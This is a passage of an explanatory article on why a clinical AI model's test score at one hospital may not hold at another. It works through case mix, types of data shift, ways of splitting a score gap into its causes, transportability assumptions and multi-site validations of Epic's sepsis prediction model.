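# Why an AI Model's Test Score at One Hospital May Not Hold at Another

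## Test scores, sites and the question of transfer

Hospitals use two broad kinds of AI model in patient care. A risk predictor takes data about a patient and outputs a number, such as the probability of death within 30 days. A language model reads and writes text to answer a clinician's question, summarise a note or draft a letter to an insurer. Developers of both kinds report test scores, often from a single hospital's patients, and every other hospital then has to guess how well the model would do on its own patients. Statisticians who work on risk predictors call this the problem of transportability.

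A typical risk predictor uses only a few variables. For example, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) works through a regression equation that uses eight predictors to estimate the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Newer predictors use far more of the patient's record. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained AI models on the whole sequence of events in an intensive care stay (laboratory orders, results, drugs, transfers) and used the first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes.

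Language models do a wider range of jobs, and their answers are harder to mark. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 121 medical tasks, drawn up with 29 clinicians, and uses 35 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) to cover the list's 22 subcategories. In 22 of the benchmarks, the model picks from predefined answers, so marking is simple. The other 13 require free-text answers, and a jury of three language models grades each one against a rubric.

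### What a score is an average of

An item is one test question or one patient case. The AI model gives an output for each item, and a marker compares it with a reference answer. The marked output is the response, which in the simplest case is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A score summarises many responses, usually by averaging them.

Write $m(f,x)$ for the mark that AI model $f$ gets on case $x$. Its score at site A is then

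$$S_A(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\,[\,m(f,x)\,],$$

the mark one would expect on a case drawn at random from site A's patients. The site is part of the definition. Suppose an AI model gets 95% of routine cases right and 60% of complicated ones. At a hospital where 80% of cases are routine it scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. At a referral centre where only 40% are routine it scores 74%. The AI model is identical in both places, and so is its accuracy on each type of case.

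A hospital can only estimate $S_A(f)$, by averaging the model's results over a sample of cases. If the model gets 88% of 500 randomly drawn cases right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate precisely, and two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

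A test at site A estimates $S_A(f)$, the model's score at that site, not $S_B(f)$, its score at another hospital. Testing 50,000 cases at site A instead of 500 would greatly shrink the margin of error around $S_A(f)$ but would not change the gap between $S_A(f)$ and $S_B(f)$. A narrow confidence interval on a published score is therefore not evidence that the score will hold at another hospital. Even the estimate of $S_A(f)$ can be wrong if the test cases are unlike the site's ordinary patients. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend taking consecutive cases, because clinical practice includes ambiguous cases as well as textbook ones.

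Taking a plain average also means choosing what to measure. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that nearly all AI evaluations treat every question as equally informative and define capability as average performance over the distribution of questions. That definition is reasonable for a detector of one rare disease, where the population that matters is the one the hospital will use it on. It becomes a problem when people treat the average as a property of the AI model alone.

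### The basic measures of accuracy

Yes-or-no predictions can be scored in several standard ways, which differ mainly in which patients they average over. For example, if 50 of 1,000 admitted patients develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), an AI model might raise an alert for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950.

| Measure | Average over | In the example |
|---|---|---|
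| Accuracy | all patients | 895 of 1,000 classified correctly, 89.5% |
| Sensitivity | patients with the condition | 40 of 50 caught, 80% |
| Specificity | patients without it | 855 of 950 left without an alert, 90% |
| Positive predictive value | alerts | 40 of 135 alerts correct, 30% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of an AI model when the condition is rare. As McKinney and colleagues note, if 5% of cases are positive, a model that labels every case negative is 95% accurate but misses every positive case. In the sepsis example, that rule would have higher accuracy than the AI model that catches four in five patients with sepsis.

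All four measures need a threshold, a level of risk above which the AI model raises an alert. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every patient with the condition scores higher than every patient without it. When Riley and colleagues applied the heart attack equation to 38,642 patients whose data had not been used to build it, the AUROC was 0.81, meaning that in about 81 of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died had the higher predicted risk.

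### Internal and external validation

AI models nearly always perform better on the data used to build them than on new data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, stress that the drop can be large even when the new patients come from the same population, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Internal validation estimates how well a model performs in the population its training data came from. A hospital might, for instance, build a model on nine tenths of its records, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has been used for testing.

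External validation tests the finished AI model, unchanged, on data from somewhere else. Riley and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer equation built on 1,546 patients from Rotterdam and tested on 686 patients from a German study group. Some papers, including *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025), also count data from a later period as external, but transfer between hospitals has to be tested at a new site.

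External tests are much rarer than internal ones. *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* found internal validation for 93.8% of the equations and AI models it covered and external validation for 21.6%. All the externally validated ones were conventional regressions rather than machine learning models. In intensive care, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* found external validation in a third of the studies it reviewed. In studies that reported both internal and external results, the AUROC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the external data.

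A lower score at another hospital is unsurprising. Collins and colleagues write that variation between places and periods is to be expected, and that no one can ever prove a prediction model "always valid". The phrase "a validated model" is misleading because it leaves out where and on which patients the model was validated.

### Why hospitals seldom test on the same cases

Privacy is an obstacle to the obvious remedy, a common set of patient cases on which everybody tests. Burkhart and colleagues describe health records as private, controlled by each institution and full of local recording conventions, and they note that large breaches of health data have made institutions more wary of pooling records. Of the 35 benchmarks in MedHELM, 14 are private and seven more require approval for access. Bedi and colleagues say the 14 datasets are withheld because of privacy and regulation, and also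 to keep them out of the training data of future language models, which would make them invalid as tests.

There are exceptions. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston makes de-identified intensive care records available to researchers with the right credentials, and a good deal of the field's work rests on that one collection. Still, the usual situation is that hospital A reports a score for one AI model on its own patients and hospital B reports a score for another AI model on different patients. Subtracting one from the other mixes two things:

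$$S_A(f) - S_B(g) = [\,S_A(f) - S_A(g)\,] + [\,S_A(g) - S_B(g)\,].$$

The first bracket is the difference between the AI models' scores on the same cases, which is what a buyer wants to know. The second is the difference the site makes to a single AI model's score. The published numbers give only the sum. If $f$ scored 88% at A and $g$ scored 80% at B, then $f$ may be better, or A's cases may be easier. $f$ may even be worse, if A's cases are easy enough to outweigh that.

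One solution is for the hospitals to share their AI models instead of their patient records. If each hospital runs both models on its own patients, the four scores separate the two brackets. But somebody has to organise this, and it doesn't help with already published scores from AI models that only one hospital ever ran.

### The claim for item response theory

Some researchers propose a statistical solution instead. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use hospitals to illustrate why average scores fail. If each language model has been tested on a different hospital's data, and privacy prevents sharing that data, comparing their average scores is unreliable. The paper proposes using item response theory (IRT), a family of measurement models from educational testing that uses many test takers' past answers to estimate each item's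 difficulty separately from each test taker's ability. The researchers write that average scores from one hospital "may not generalize to another, but IRT-based evaluation can".

Anyone who has run an external validation would agree with the first half of that sentence, but the second half is a much stronger claim. If it is right, a hospital could test an AI model on its own records, keep those records private, and still get a score that means the same thing at the hospital across town. Truong and colleagues offer the claim as an illustration of results from 22 general benchmarks. One of these, MedQA, consists of medical exam questions, but none consists of hospital records, so the claim is an extrapolation for hospitals.

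Item response theory assumes that an AI model's ability stays constant across hospitals, so the model should score lower where the cases are harder. To predict its score at a new hospital from its ability, one must know how difficult that hospital's cases are.

### Three questions about transfer

"Does the score transfer?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

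1. Does the score stay the same, so that $S_A(f)$ is close to $S_B(f)$?
2. Does the ranking stay the same, so that an AI model that beats another at site A also beats it at site B?
3. Does the score predict benefit in use, meaning better care or less wasted work once clinicians have the AI model in front of them?

A hospital that has to forecast how many patients an AI model will miss needs to know whether the model's test score at another hospital will hold at its own. If it only has to choose between two products, the forecast can be wrong as long as the product that did better at the other hospital also does better at its own.

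Burkhart and colleagues found that three types of AI model scored lower on average when moved to another health system, but their ranking stayed the same. They used 122,251 intensive care stays from three US health systems to compare AI models at the system that supplied their training data with AI models brought in from another system. Average AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.785 for their event-sequence model, from 0.793 to 0.715 for LightGBM (a method that combines many decision trees) and from 0.764 to 0.687 for logistic regression.

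On a different measure the order did change. The area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC, summarises the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity. By that measure LightGBM led at home by 0.345 to 0.341 and trailed by 0.256 to 0.315 away. A lead of 0.004 is close to a tie, so this is a weak case of a reversal. It is better evidence of something more practical: a test at the home site would have shown a buyer almost no difference between two AI models that differed a good deal elsewhere. (The event-sequence model may also have had some help. Its last step is a simple regression for each outcome, which the paper describes as fitted on each dataset's own training records, so part of its smaller loss could come from local adjustment.)

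A lower score at another hospital does not by itself show that something is wrong with the AI model. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), researchers held out one hospital at a time and measured prediction error there. For several hospitals, the ordinary comparison showed a gap between internal and external performance, which many readers would take as a reason not to deploy the model. Comparing only outside patients who resembled those used to develop the model could change that conclusion. Error grew as patients became less similar to those in the development data. Part of the fall in score may therefore come from a difference in patients, but the model may still predict poorly at a hospital whose patients differ.

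The third question needs a different kind of evidence. A correct alert does no good if it arrives after the doctor has acted, or if staff have learned to ignore alerts. Riley and colleagues treat clinical usefulness as a separate step after predictive performance, and note that a prediction model whose risk estimates are somewhat inaccurate may still lead to better decisions. For language models, McKinney and colleagues likewise separate tests of capability from tests in the intended clinical setting, which extend to randomised trials. Item response theory can help answer the first two questions at most, because it analyses marked answers, which contain no information about what happened to patients.

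Studies that could answer the third question are scarce. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 used real patient data. Nineteen of the studies using real patient data were prospective randomised trials.

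## How differences between sites change a score

An AI model's score can differ between two hospitals because the patients differ, the records differ, the hospitals disagree about the correct answer, or staff act differently around the model. Differences in case mix, the make-up of a site's cases by severity and type, are the simplest to work through and can reverse a ranking on their own.

### Case mix and a reversed ranking

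Suppose the AI model from the earlier example, X, gets 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right, and another model, Y, gets 90% and 70% right. At site A, 80% of cases are easy, compared with 30% at site B.

| | Score at site A | Score at site B |
|---|---|---|
| AI model X | 88.0% | 70.5% |
| AI model Y | 86.0% | 76.0% |

Both AI models score lower at B, and their ranking reverses, because X scores higher than Y only where more than two thirds of the cases are easy. A buyer at B who relied on A's results would pick the worse model.

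Comparisons become even more misleading when each AI model has been tested at only one hospital. If X was tested only at B and Y only at A, Y appears to lead by 15.5 points (86.0% against 70.5%). With the sites swapped, X appears to lead by 12. The gaps are smaller when both models are tested at the same site, with X ahead by 2 points at A and Y ahead by 5.5 at B.

The reversal happens only if each AI model is better at a different type of case. If Y beat X on both easy and hard cases, Y would lead at every site, whatever its mix of cases.

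Case mix also varies inside a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) tested one sepsis detector across the departments of a hospital in Mallorca. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.975 in the emergency department to 0.857 in critical care. A hospital-wide score therefore depends partly on how many patients each department contributes.

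### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify differences between sites by which part of the data changes. Each case has inputs (also called covariates), such as age and laboratory results, and an outcome, such as death within 30 days. For a language model, the input is the question or the patient's notes, and the reference answer plays the part of the outcome. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

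$$P(\text{inputs},\text{outcome}) = P(\text{inputs})\,P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{inputs}) = P(\text{outcome})\,P(\text{inputs}\mid\text{outcome}).$$

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) defines the usual types of shift from these pieces:

- **Covariate shift:** $P(\text{inputs})$ changes and $P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{inputs})$ does not. Site B has older patients, but a 70-year-old with given test results runs the same risk at both sites.
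- **Label shift:** $P(\text{outcome})$ changes and $P(\text{inputs}\mid\text{outcome})$ does not. Pneumonia is more common at site B but produces the same symptoms there.
- **Concept shift:** $P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{inputs})$ changes and $P(\text{inputs})$ does not. Site B treats the same patients by a better protocol, so more of them survive.

Label shift normally changes $P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{inputs})$ as well, since a cough and a fever are more likely to mean pneumonia where pneumonia is common. If pneumonia is more common at site B than at site A, a predicted risk that was right at A will be too low at B.

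Real differences between hospitals fit these types unevenly.

| Difference between sites | Type of shift |
|---|---|
| More hard cases, recognisable from the inputs | Covariate shift |
| Condition more common, with the same signs | Label shift |
| Different equipment, note style, language or testing habits | Often covariate and concept shift together |
| Different definition of the correct answer | Concept shift |
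| Different unit scored (patient, stay, hour) | None, because the score measures something else |
| Staff choose which patients the AI model sees | Covariate shift if the inputs capture the reasons for the choice, otherwise concept shift too |
| Staff treat patients in response to the output | Concept shift, caused by the AI model's own use |

### Prevalence and the meaning of an alert

Under label shift, an AI model can be just as good at spotting a condition and still give much less trustworthy alerts. Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value:

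$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}.$$

Suppose an AI model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. At a site where the prevalence is 7.1%, 71 of every 1,000 patients have the condition. The model detects about 43 of them and raises about 93 false alerts among the other 929, so its positive predictive value is about 0.31, and nearly one in three of the alerts nurses receive is correct. At a site where the prevalence is 2.2%, it detects about 13 of 22 and raises about 98 false alerts, so the value drops to 0.12, and only about one alert in eight is correct.

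Accuracy rises slightly, from 87.9% to 89.3%, even though the other measure falls sharply. Accuracy rises because the AI model does better on patients without the condition, and the low-prevalence site has more of them.

### Why AUROC can change

AUROC does not depend on prevalence in the sense that if a site doubled its number of sick patients by adding more of exactly the same kind, its AUROC would not change. AUROC compares one patient who has the condition with one who does not, so the ratio between the two groups does not affect it.

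The AUROC depends on who is in the groups with and without the condition. Suppose an AI model ranks a patient with the condition above a healthy person 95% of the time, but above a patient with a similar-looking illness only 65% of the time. At a site where 90% of the patients without the condition are healthy and the other 10% have the similar-looking illness, the AUROC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.92. At a referral centre where only 40% of them are healthy, it is 0.77, even if the prevalence is the same at both sites.

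Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that how a tool's performance changes between sites depends on the causal direction of the prediction. A diagnostic tool works backwards from effects (symptoms) to their cause (a disease). If sites differ only in how common the disease is, AUROC stays the same but calibration (the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies) does not. A prognostic tool works forwards from patient characteristics to a later event. If sites differ only in those characteristics, a well-calibrated tool stays calibrated but its AUROC changes.

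To check this, van Amsterdam took 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular prediction models from a published review. AUROC did vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The rule is also only as good as its assumption that nothing but case mix differs. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested an equation that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy, which is a prognostic task. On 100 patients from elsewhere the AUROC was 0.718, against 0.708 in the development data, but the predicted odds of inflammation were on average nearly three times too high. Van Amsterdam's rule gives the opposite pattern for a prognostic tool, so something other than the measured patient characteristics probably differed. (With 100 patients, the confidence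 interval for the AUROC ran from 0.576 to 0.831, so it may have changed too.)

Van Amsterdam concludes that a changed AUROC is no cause for concern in a prognostic tool. This seems right about the validity of the equation, but at a hospital where the AUROC is lower, the tool still separates patients less well.

### Records, reference answers and staff

Researchers disagree on how to classify a change of scanner. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts it as covariate shift, whereas *A Causal Framework* treats it as a change in how the same disease appears in the image. If site B's scanner is blurrier than site A's and hides small tumours, a patient whose image looks normal is more likely to have a tumour at B than at A. Covariate shift requires that probability to be the same at both sites, so adjusting for the mix of images will not correct the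 problem.

Missing tests cause a similar problem. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls differences in what information staff record, and when, "clinical presence shift". Two hospitals could have identical patients with the same true risks but record different inputs for them, and the same inputs could imply different things about the outcome at each hospital.

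King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, moved AI models from a Boston hospital to four US regions and found notable regional differences in the values and frequency of measurements. One blood-pressure field lacked data in two of the regions, so they had to merge it with other fields that recorded the same thing. When a patient had no earlier reading to carry forward, they filled the gap with a normal value and added a flag to mark it. A normal value is a sensible guess if staff skipped the test because the patient looked well. But at a hospital where staff skip tests because the laboratory is closed, the same rule makes sick patients look healthy, and whatever the AI model has learned about the flag is wrong too.

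For language models, the equivalent is how clinicians write. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, depending on the department, so the same text can call for different answers (concept shift). Notes in a language that site A's test didn't include are a more extreme case, because A's results provide no evidence about them.

A hospital can detect some of these differences before it has any outcomes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method that uses unlabelled chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to distinguish prevalence shift, covariate shift and mixtures of the two. The method does not cover concept shift, which unlabelled images cannot reveal in general because the correct answers can change while the images stay the same.

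**The correct answer.** Sepsis has several competing definitions. Borges-Sa and colleagues kept a modified version of an older one, which requires at least two signs of inflammation plus evidence of organ dysfunction, partly because the newer Sepsis-3 criteria were less sensitive in their patients. A specialist team confirmed each case within hours of detection, whereas many other datasets take the diagnosis from billing or discharge codes. A patient with the same record could therefore count as a sepsis case at one hospital but not at another, so the same output from the AI model would be marked correct at one and wrong at the other.

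**Hospitals may score different units.** In the Mallorca data, 9,301 of 203,755 patients (4.6%) had sepsis, while 11,864 of 218,715 episodes of care (5.4%) involved it. The prevalence changes with the unit even though the hospital and the period are the same. The effect is larger for AI models that make a prediction every hour, as in one of King and colleagues' tasks. A patient who stays ten days then contributes 240 predictions and a patient who stays two days contributes 48, so long-stay patients dominate the average. Two hospitals that score different units are reporting different quantities, which is not a shift in any of the three senses. Recomputing one hospital's score using the other's unit fixes the mismatch.

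Timing can also affect a score. Borges-Sa and colleagues used data from the 48 hours before the team confirmed sepsis, but a detector on a live ward has to work without knowing when that will happen.

Before a model produces its output, staff decide which patients reach each department and which tests they get. Borges-Sa and colleagues note that patients usually arrive on a ward for another main problem, so sepsis there is more often a complication that develops during the stay than the reason for admission. If the model's inputs don't record why staff sent a patient to that ward, two patients with the same inputs can have different risks.

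An AI model's score depends on how staff respond to its output. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Its positive predictive value would be 50% if nobody reacted. If staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of the deteriorations, only 30 alerts count as correct and the value falls to 30%. The model therefore scores worse when staff prevent more deteriorations. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) addresses this by defining performance under a stated treatment policy, and shows that ordinary performance measures are biased when the aim is to predict what would happen under a different policy.

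The three shifts also don't cover cases where clinicians edit an AI model's draft before anyone grades it. The score then measures the combined work of the clinician and the AI model.

### Splitting a gap into its causes

If an AI model scores lower at site B, the hospital needs to know how much of the drop comes from different cases and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose that, in the earlier example of AI model X, B uses a stricter reference answer for hard cases, which cuts X's accuracy on them from 60% to 50%. X then scores 63.5% at B, 24.5 points below its 88.0% at A.

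Write $m_A(x)$ for X's average mark at site A on cases with inputs $x$, and $m_B(x)$ for the same at site B. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard two-part split, which in this notation is

$$S_B - S_A = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[m_A]-\mathbb{E}_A[m_A]}_{\text{different cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[m_B-m_A]}_{\text{changed relation}}.$$

If X did as well on each type of case at B as it did at A, its score at B would be $\mathbb{E}_B[m_A] = 70.5\%$. So 17.5 points of the fall come from different cases and 7 from the changed relation.

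The split depends on which site's cases are used to measure the effect of the changed relation. This formula uses B's cases, 70% of which are hard. On A's cases, only 20% of which are hard, the same change lowers the score by just 2 points. A more serious problem arises if B has patients of a kind that A never sees, such as children, because $m_A(x)$ is then undefined for them.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with both problems by comparing the sites on a shared distribution $C$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common at both. Its density is proportional to $p_A(x)\,p_B(x)/(p_A(x)+p_B(x))$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the densities of the inputs at the two sites. The gap then has three parts:

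$$S_B - S_A = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[m_A]-\mathbb{E}_A[m_A]}_{\text{different cases, A to shared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C[m_B-m_A]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_B[m_B]-\mathbb{E}_C[m_B]}_{\text{different cases, shared to B}}.$$

| Changed relation measured on | Points lost to different cases | Points lost to changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| B's cases | 17.5 | 7.0 |
| A's cases | 22.5 | 2.0 |
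| Shared distribution | 20.3 | 4.2 |

Cai and colleagues estimate the three parts by training a classifier to guess which site each case came from, then giving more weight to the cases whose site it cannot tell. The method requires inputs and marked outputs from both sites, but B needs only enough marked cases to test an AI model, not to train a new one.

In the researchers' main example, an AI model that predicts employment from demographic census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. But the researchers had left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland are on average more educated. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

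A "changed relation" can therefore mean that an important variable is missing from the inputs, and not that the disease or the labour market works differently at the new site. *A Causal Framework* makes the same point more generally, that a difference in one hidden cause can change the inputs, the prevalence and the relation between them at once, even though every underlying mechanism is the same.

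#### The same split for AUROC

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that separate a case-mix effect from wrong coefficients in a risk equation. One benchmark is the AUROC the equation would have at the new site if its predicted risks were exactly right there. The analyst computes it by simulating outcomes many times from the new patients' predicted risks and calculating the AUROC on the simulated outcomes. The difference between the original AUROC and the benchmark reflects case mix, while the difference between the benchmark and the observed AUROC reflects a poor fit at the new site.

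Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, used simulations to show why it is worth comparing a model's AUROC at a new site with a benchmark, the AUROC it would have there if its equation were right for the new patients. In one simulation, the equation was right at both sites, but the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 because the new patients were more alike. In another, the new patients were more varied and the predictor's true effect was weaker. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, but the benchmark was 0.96, so the model had transferred less well than the unchanged score suggested.

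An equation for predicting death within six months of a brain injury had an AUROC of 0.71 at development and between 0.64 and 0.85 on 14 other datasets. Two of those datasets gave similar AUROCs, 0.68 and 0.69, for different reasons. The benchmark, which is the AUROC expected from case mix alone, was 0.69 for one of them, so case mix explains nearly all of the fall. It was 0.77 for the other, so the equation fitted those patients badly, but they were more varied, which kept the AUROC from falling further.

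The benchmark needs much less data than Cai and colleagues' method. A hospital needs the equation, its published AUROC, and inputs and outcomes for its own patients, but no patient records from the development site. The benchmark works only for AI models that output a probability.

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) first check whether the new patients differ enough from the original ones for an external test to measure transfer. They fit a "membership model" that predicts which dataset a patient came from, using the predictors and the outcome. If this model does little better than chance, the external test has mostly repeated the internal one. They also compare the mean and spread of the linear predictor, the weighted sum of patient characteristics that the prediction model converts into a risk. A wider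 spread usually means a higher AUROC.

Their example is an equation for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, built on 1,295 primary care patients with an AUROC of 0.79.

| Validation data | AUROC of the membership model | AUROC of the clot equation | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, first dataset | 0.56 | 0.76 | Too high |
| Primary care, second dataset | 0.71 | 0.82 | About right |
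| Secondary care | 0.68 | 0.85 | Too low |

The AUROC rose in the two datasets whose patients differed most from the original patients, so a score can rise at a new site. In the dataset that most resembled the development data, the predicted risks were still too high, because 16% of patients had a clot, compared with 22% of the original patients.

The membership model needs individual records from both sites, but privacy rules often prevent sites from sharing them. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the mean and spread of the linear predictor, which disclose no individual patient's data. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, proposes a weighting method that also separates case mix from a failure to generalise.

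### When a result carries over

All of these splits explain a score gap after the new site has labeled its own cases. A hospital has to make assumptions to forecast a score at a site that has no outcomes yet.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, state two assumptions. First, patients with the same inputs must have the same distribution of outcomes at both sites. Second, every kind of patient at site B must be able to appear at site A. Under these assumptions, $S_B = \mathbb{E}_B[m_A]$, which an analyst can estimate by reweighting A's marked cases to resemble B's patients. This requires inputs and outcomes from site A but only inputs from site B. The result holds even if the AI model predicts poorly, because the assumptions concern only the patients.

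In the original example, where B's reference answers match A's, this gives exactly 70.5% for AI model X. The score changes even though both assumptions hold, because easy and hard cases have different error rates and B has more hard ones. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable like case difficulty a prediction error modifier.

The second assumption is more plausible for some new populations than for others. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) gives the example of a heart disease equation built on patients in Manchester hospitals. The equation could be applied to patients in all UK hospitals, a population that includes the original one, or to patients who visit their family doctor, a separate population in which many may be healthier than anyone in the hospital data.

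The first assumption is harder to check. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such an assumption is justified. Their subject is the effect of a treatment, estimated by an experiment in one population and needed in another, though they note that the approach also helps with purely statistical findings. Write $t$ for the treatment, $y$ for the outcome and $z$ for some measured characteristics that the treatment does not affect. Their basic formula is

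$$P_B(y\mid do(t)) = \sum_z P_A(y\mid do(t), z)\,P_B(z),$$

where $do(t)$ means that an experimenter sets the treatment. The analyst takes the result for each type of person in A and averages over the types of people in B. The condition for using it is that, once $z$ and the treatment are fixed, whatever makes the two populations different has no further bearing on the outcome.

To check the condition, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and add a marker wherever the two populations might differ. They then remove the arrows into the treatment. The formula is valid if $z$ blocks every remaining path from the markers to the outcome.

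The right choice of $z$ depends on why the sites differ. Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures language skill but not age, the effect of the treatment depends on age, and New Yorkers have better language skills. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and adjusting for language skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The data on language skill, treatment and outcome can be the same in both cases, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim write that transportability "is a causal, not statistical notion".

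Hospitals face the same ambiguity. Suppose site B's patients have twice as many blood tests on record as site A's, and the AI model does worse on patients with many tests. If B's patients are sicker, a forecast of the model's score at B should allow for that. If B's doctors just order more tests, reweighting by the number of tests would make the forecast too pessimistic, assuming the model does not use that number as an input. Pearl and Bareinboim's method therefore requires experimental results from the first population, observational data from the second, and a diagram of where the two populations differ. For a hospital, the diagram has to come from people who know how each site admits, tests and treats its patients.

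## Risk prediction models scored at more than one hospital

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls the Epic Sepsis Model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. It belongs to Epic Systems, whose electronic record software has about 41% of the US inpatient market. Every 15 minutes, the model uses data from a patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold.

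Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals ran version 2, and more than 100 organisations still ran version 1, according to Epic's figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### Version 1 at eleven test sites

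Version 1 is a regression equation with fixed coefficients, so every hospital ran the same AI model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven results from outside researchers, covering 922,754 patients, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The highest of the eleven was 0.72, which is below Epic's reported range.

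The pooled figure poorly predicts the result at any one hospital. Patel and colleagues put I², the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain, at 99.7%. This doesn't show that the differences are large, because with tens of thousands of patients per site, sampling error is so small that even modest real differences push I² towards 100%. The range is easier to interpret. Nine of the eleven results come from one network of US hospitals, and they run from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

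Case mix probably explains some of that range. At the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients had it, and the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. At the other seven, 4% to 8% had it, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.72. A hospital with a lot of sepsis probably also has many patients without it who are nearly as ill, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Nine hospitals are too few to be sure, and the pattern has exceptions, such as the hospital with an AUROC of 0.60, where only 6.5% of patients had sepsis.

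### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 past encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) for retraining. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. They used scores the model had produced in real time and defined sepsis the same way at every site. For each site, they found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

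| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

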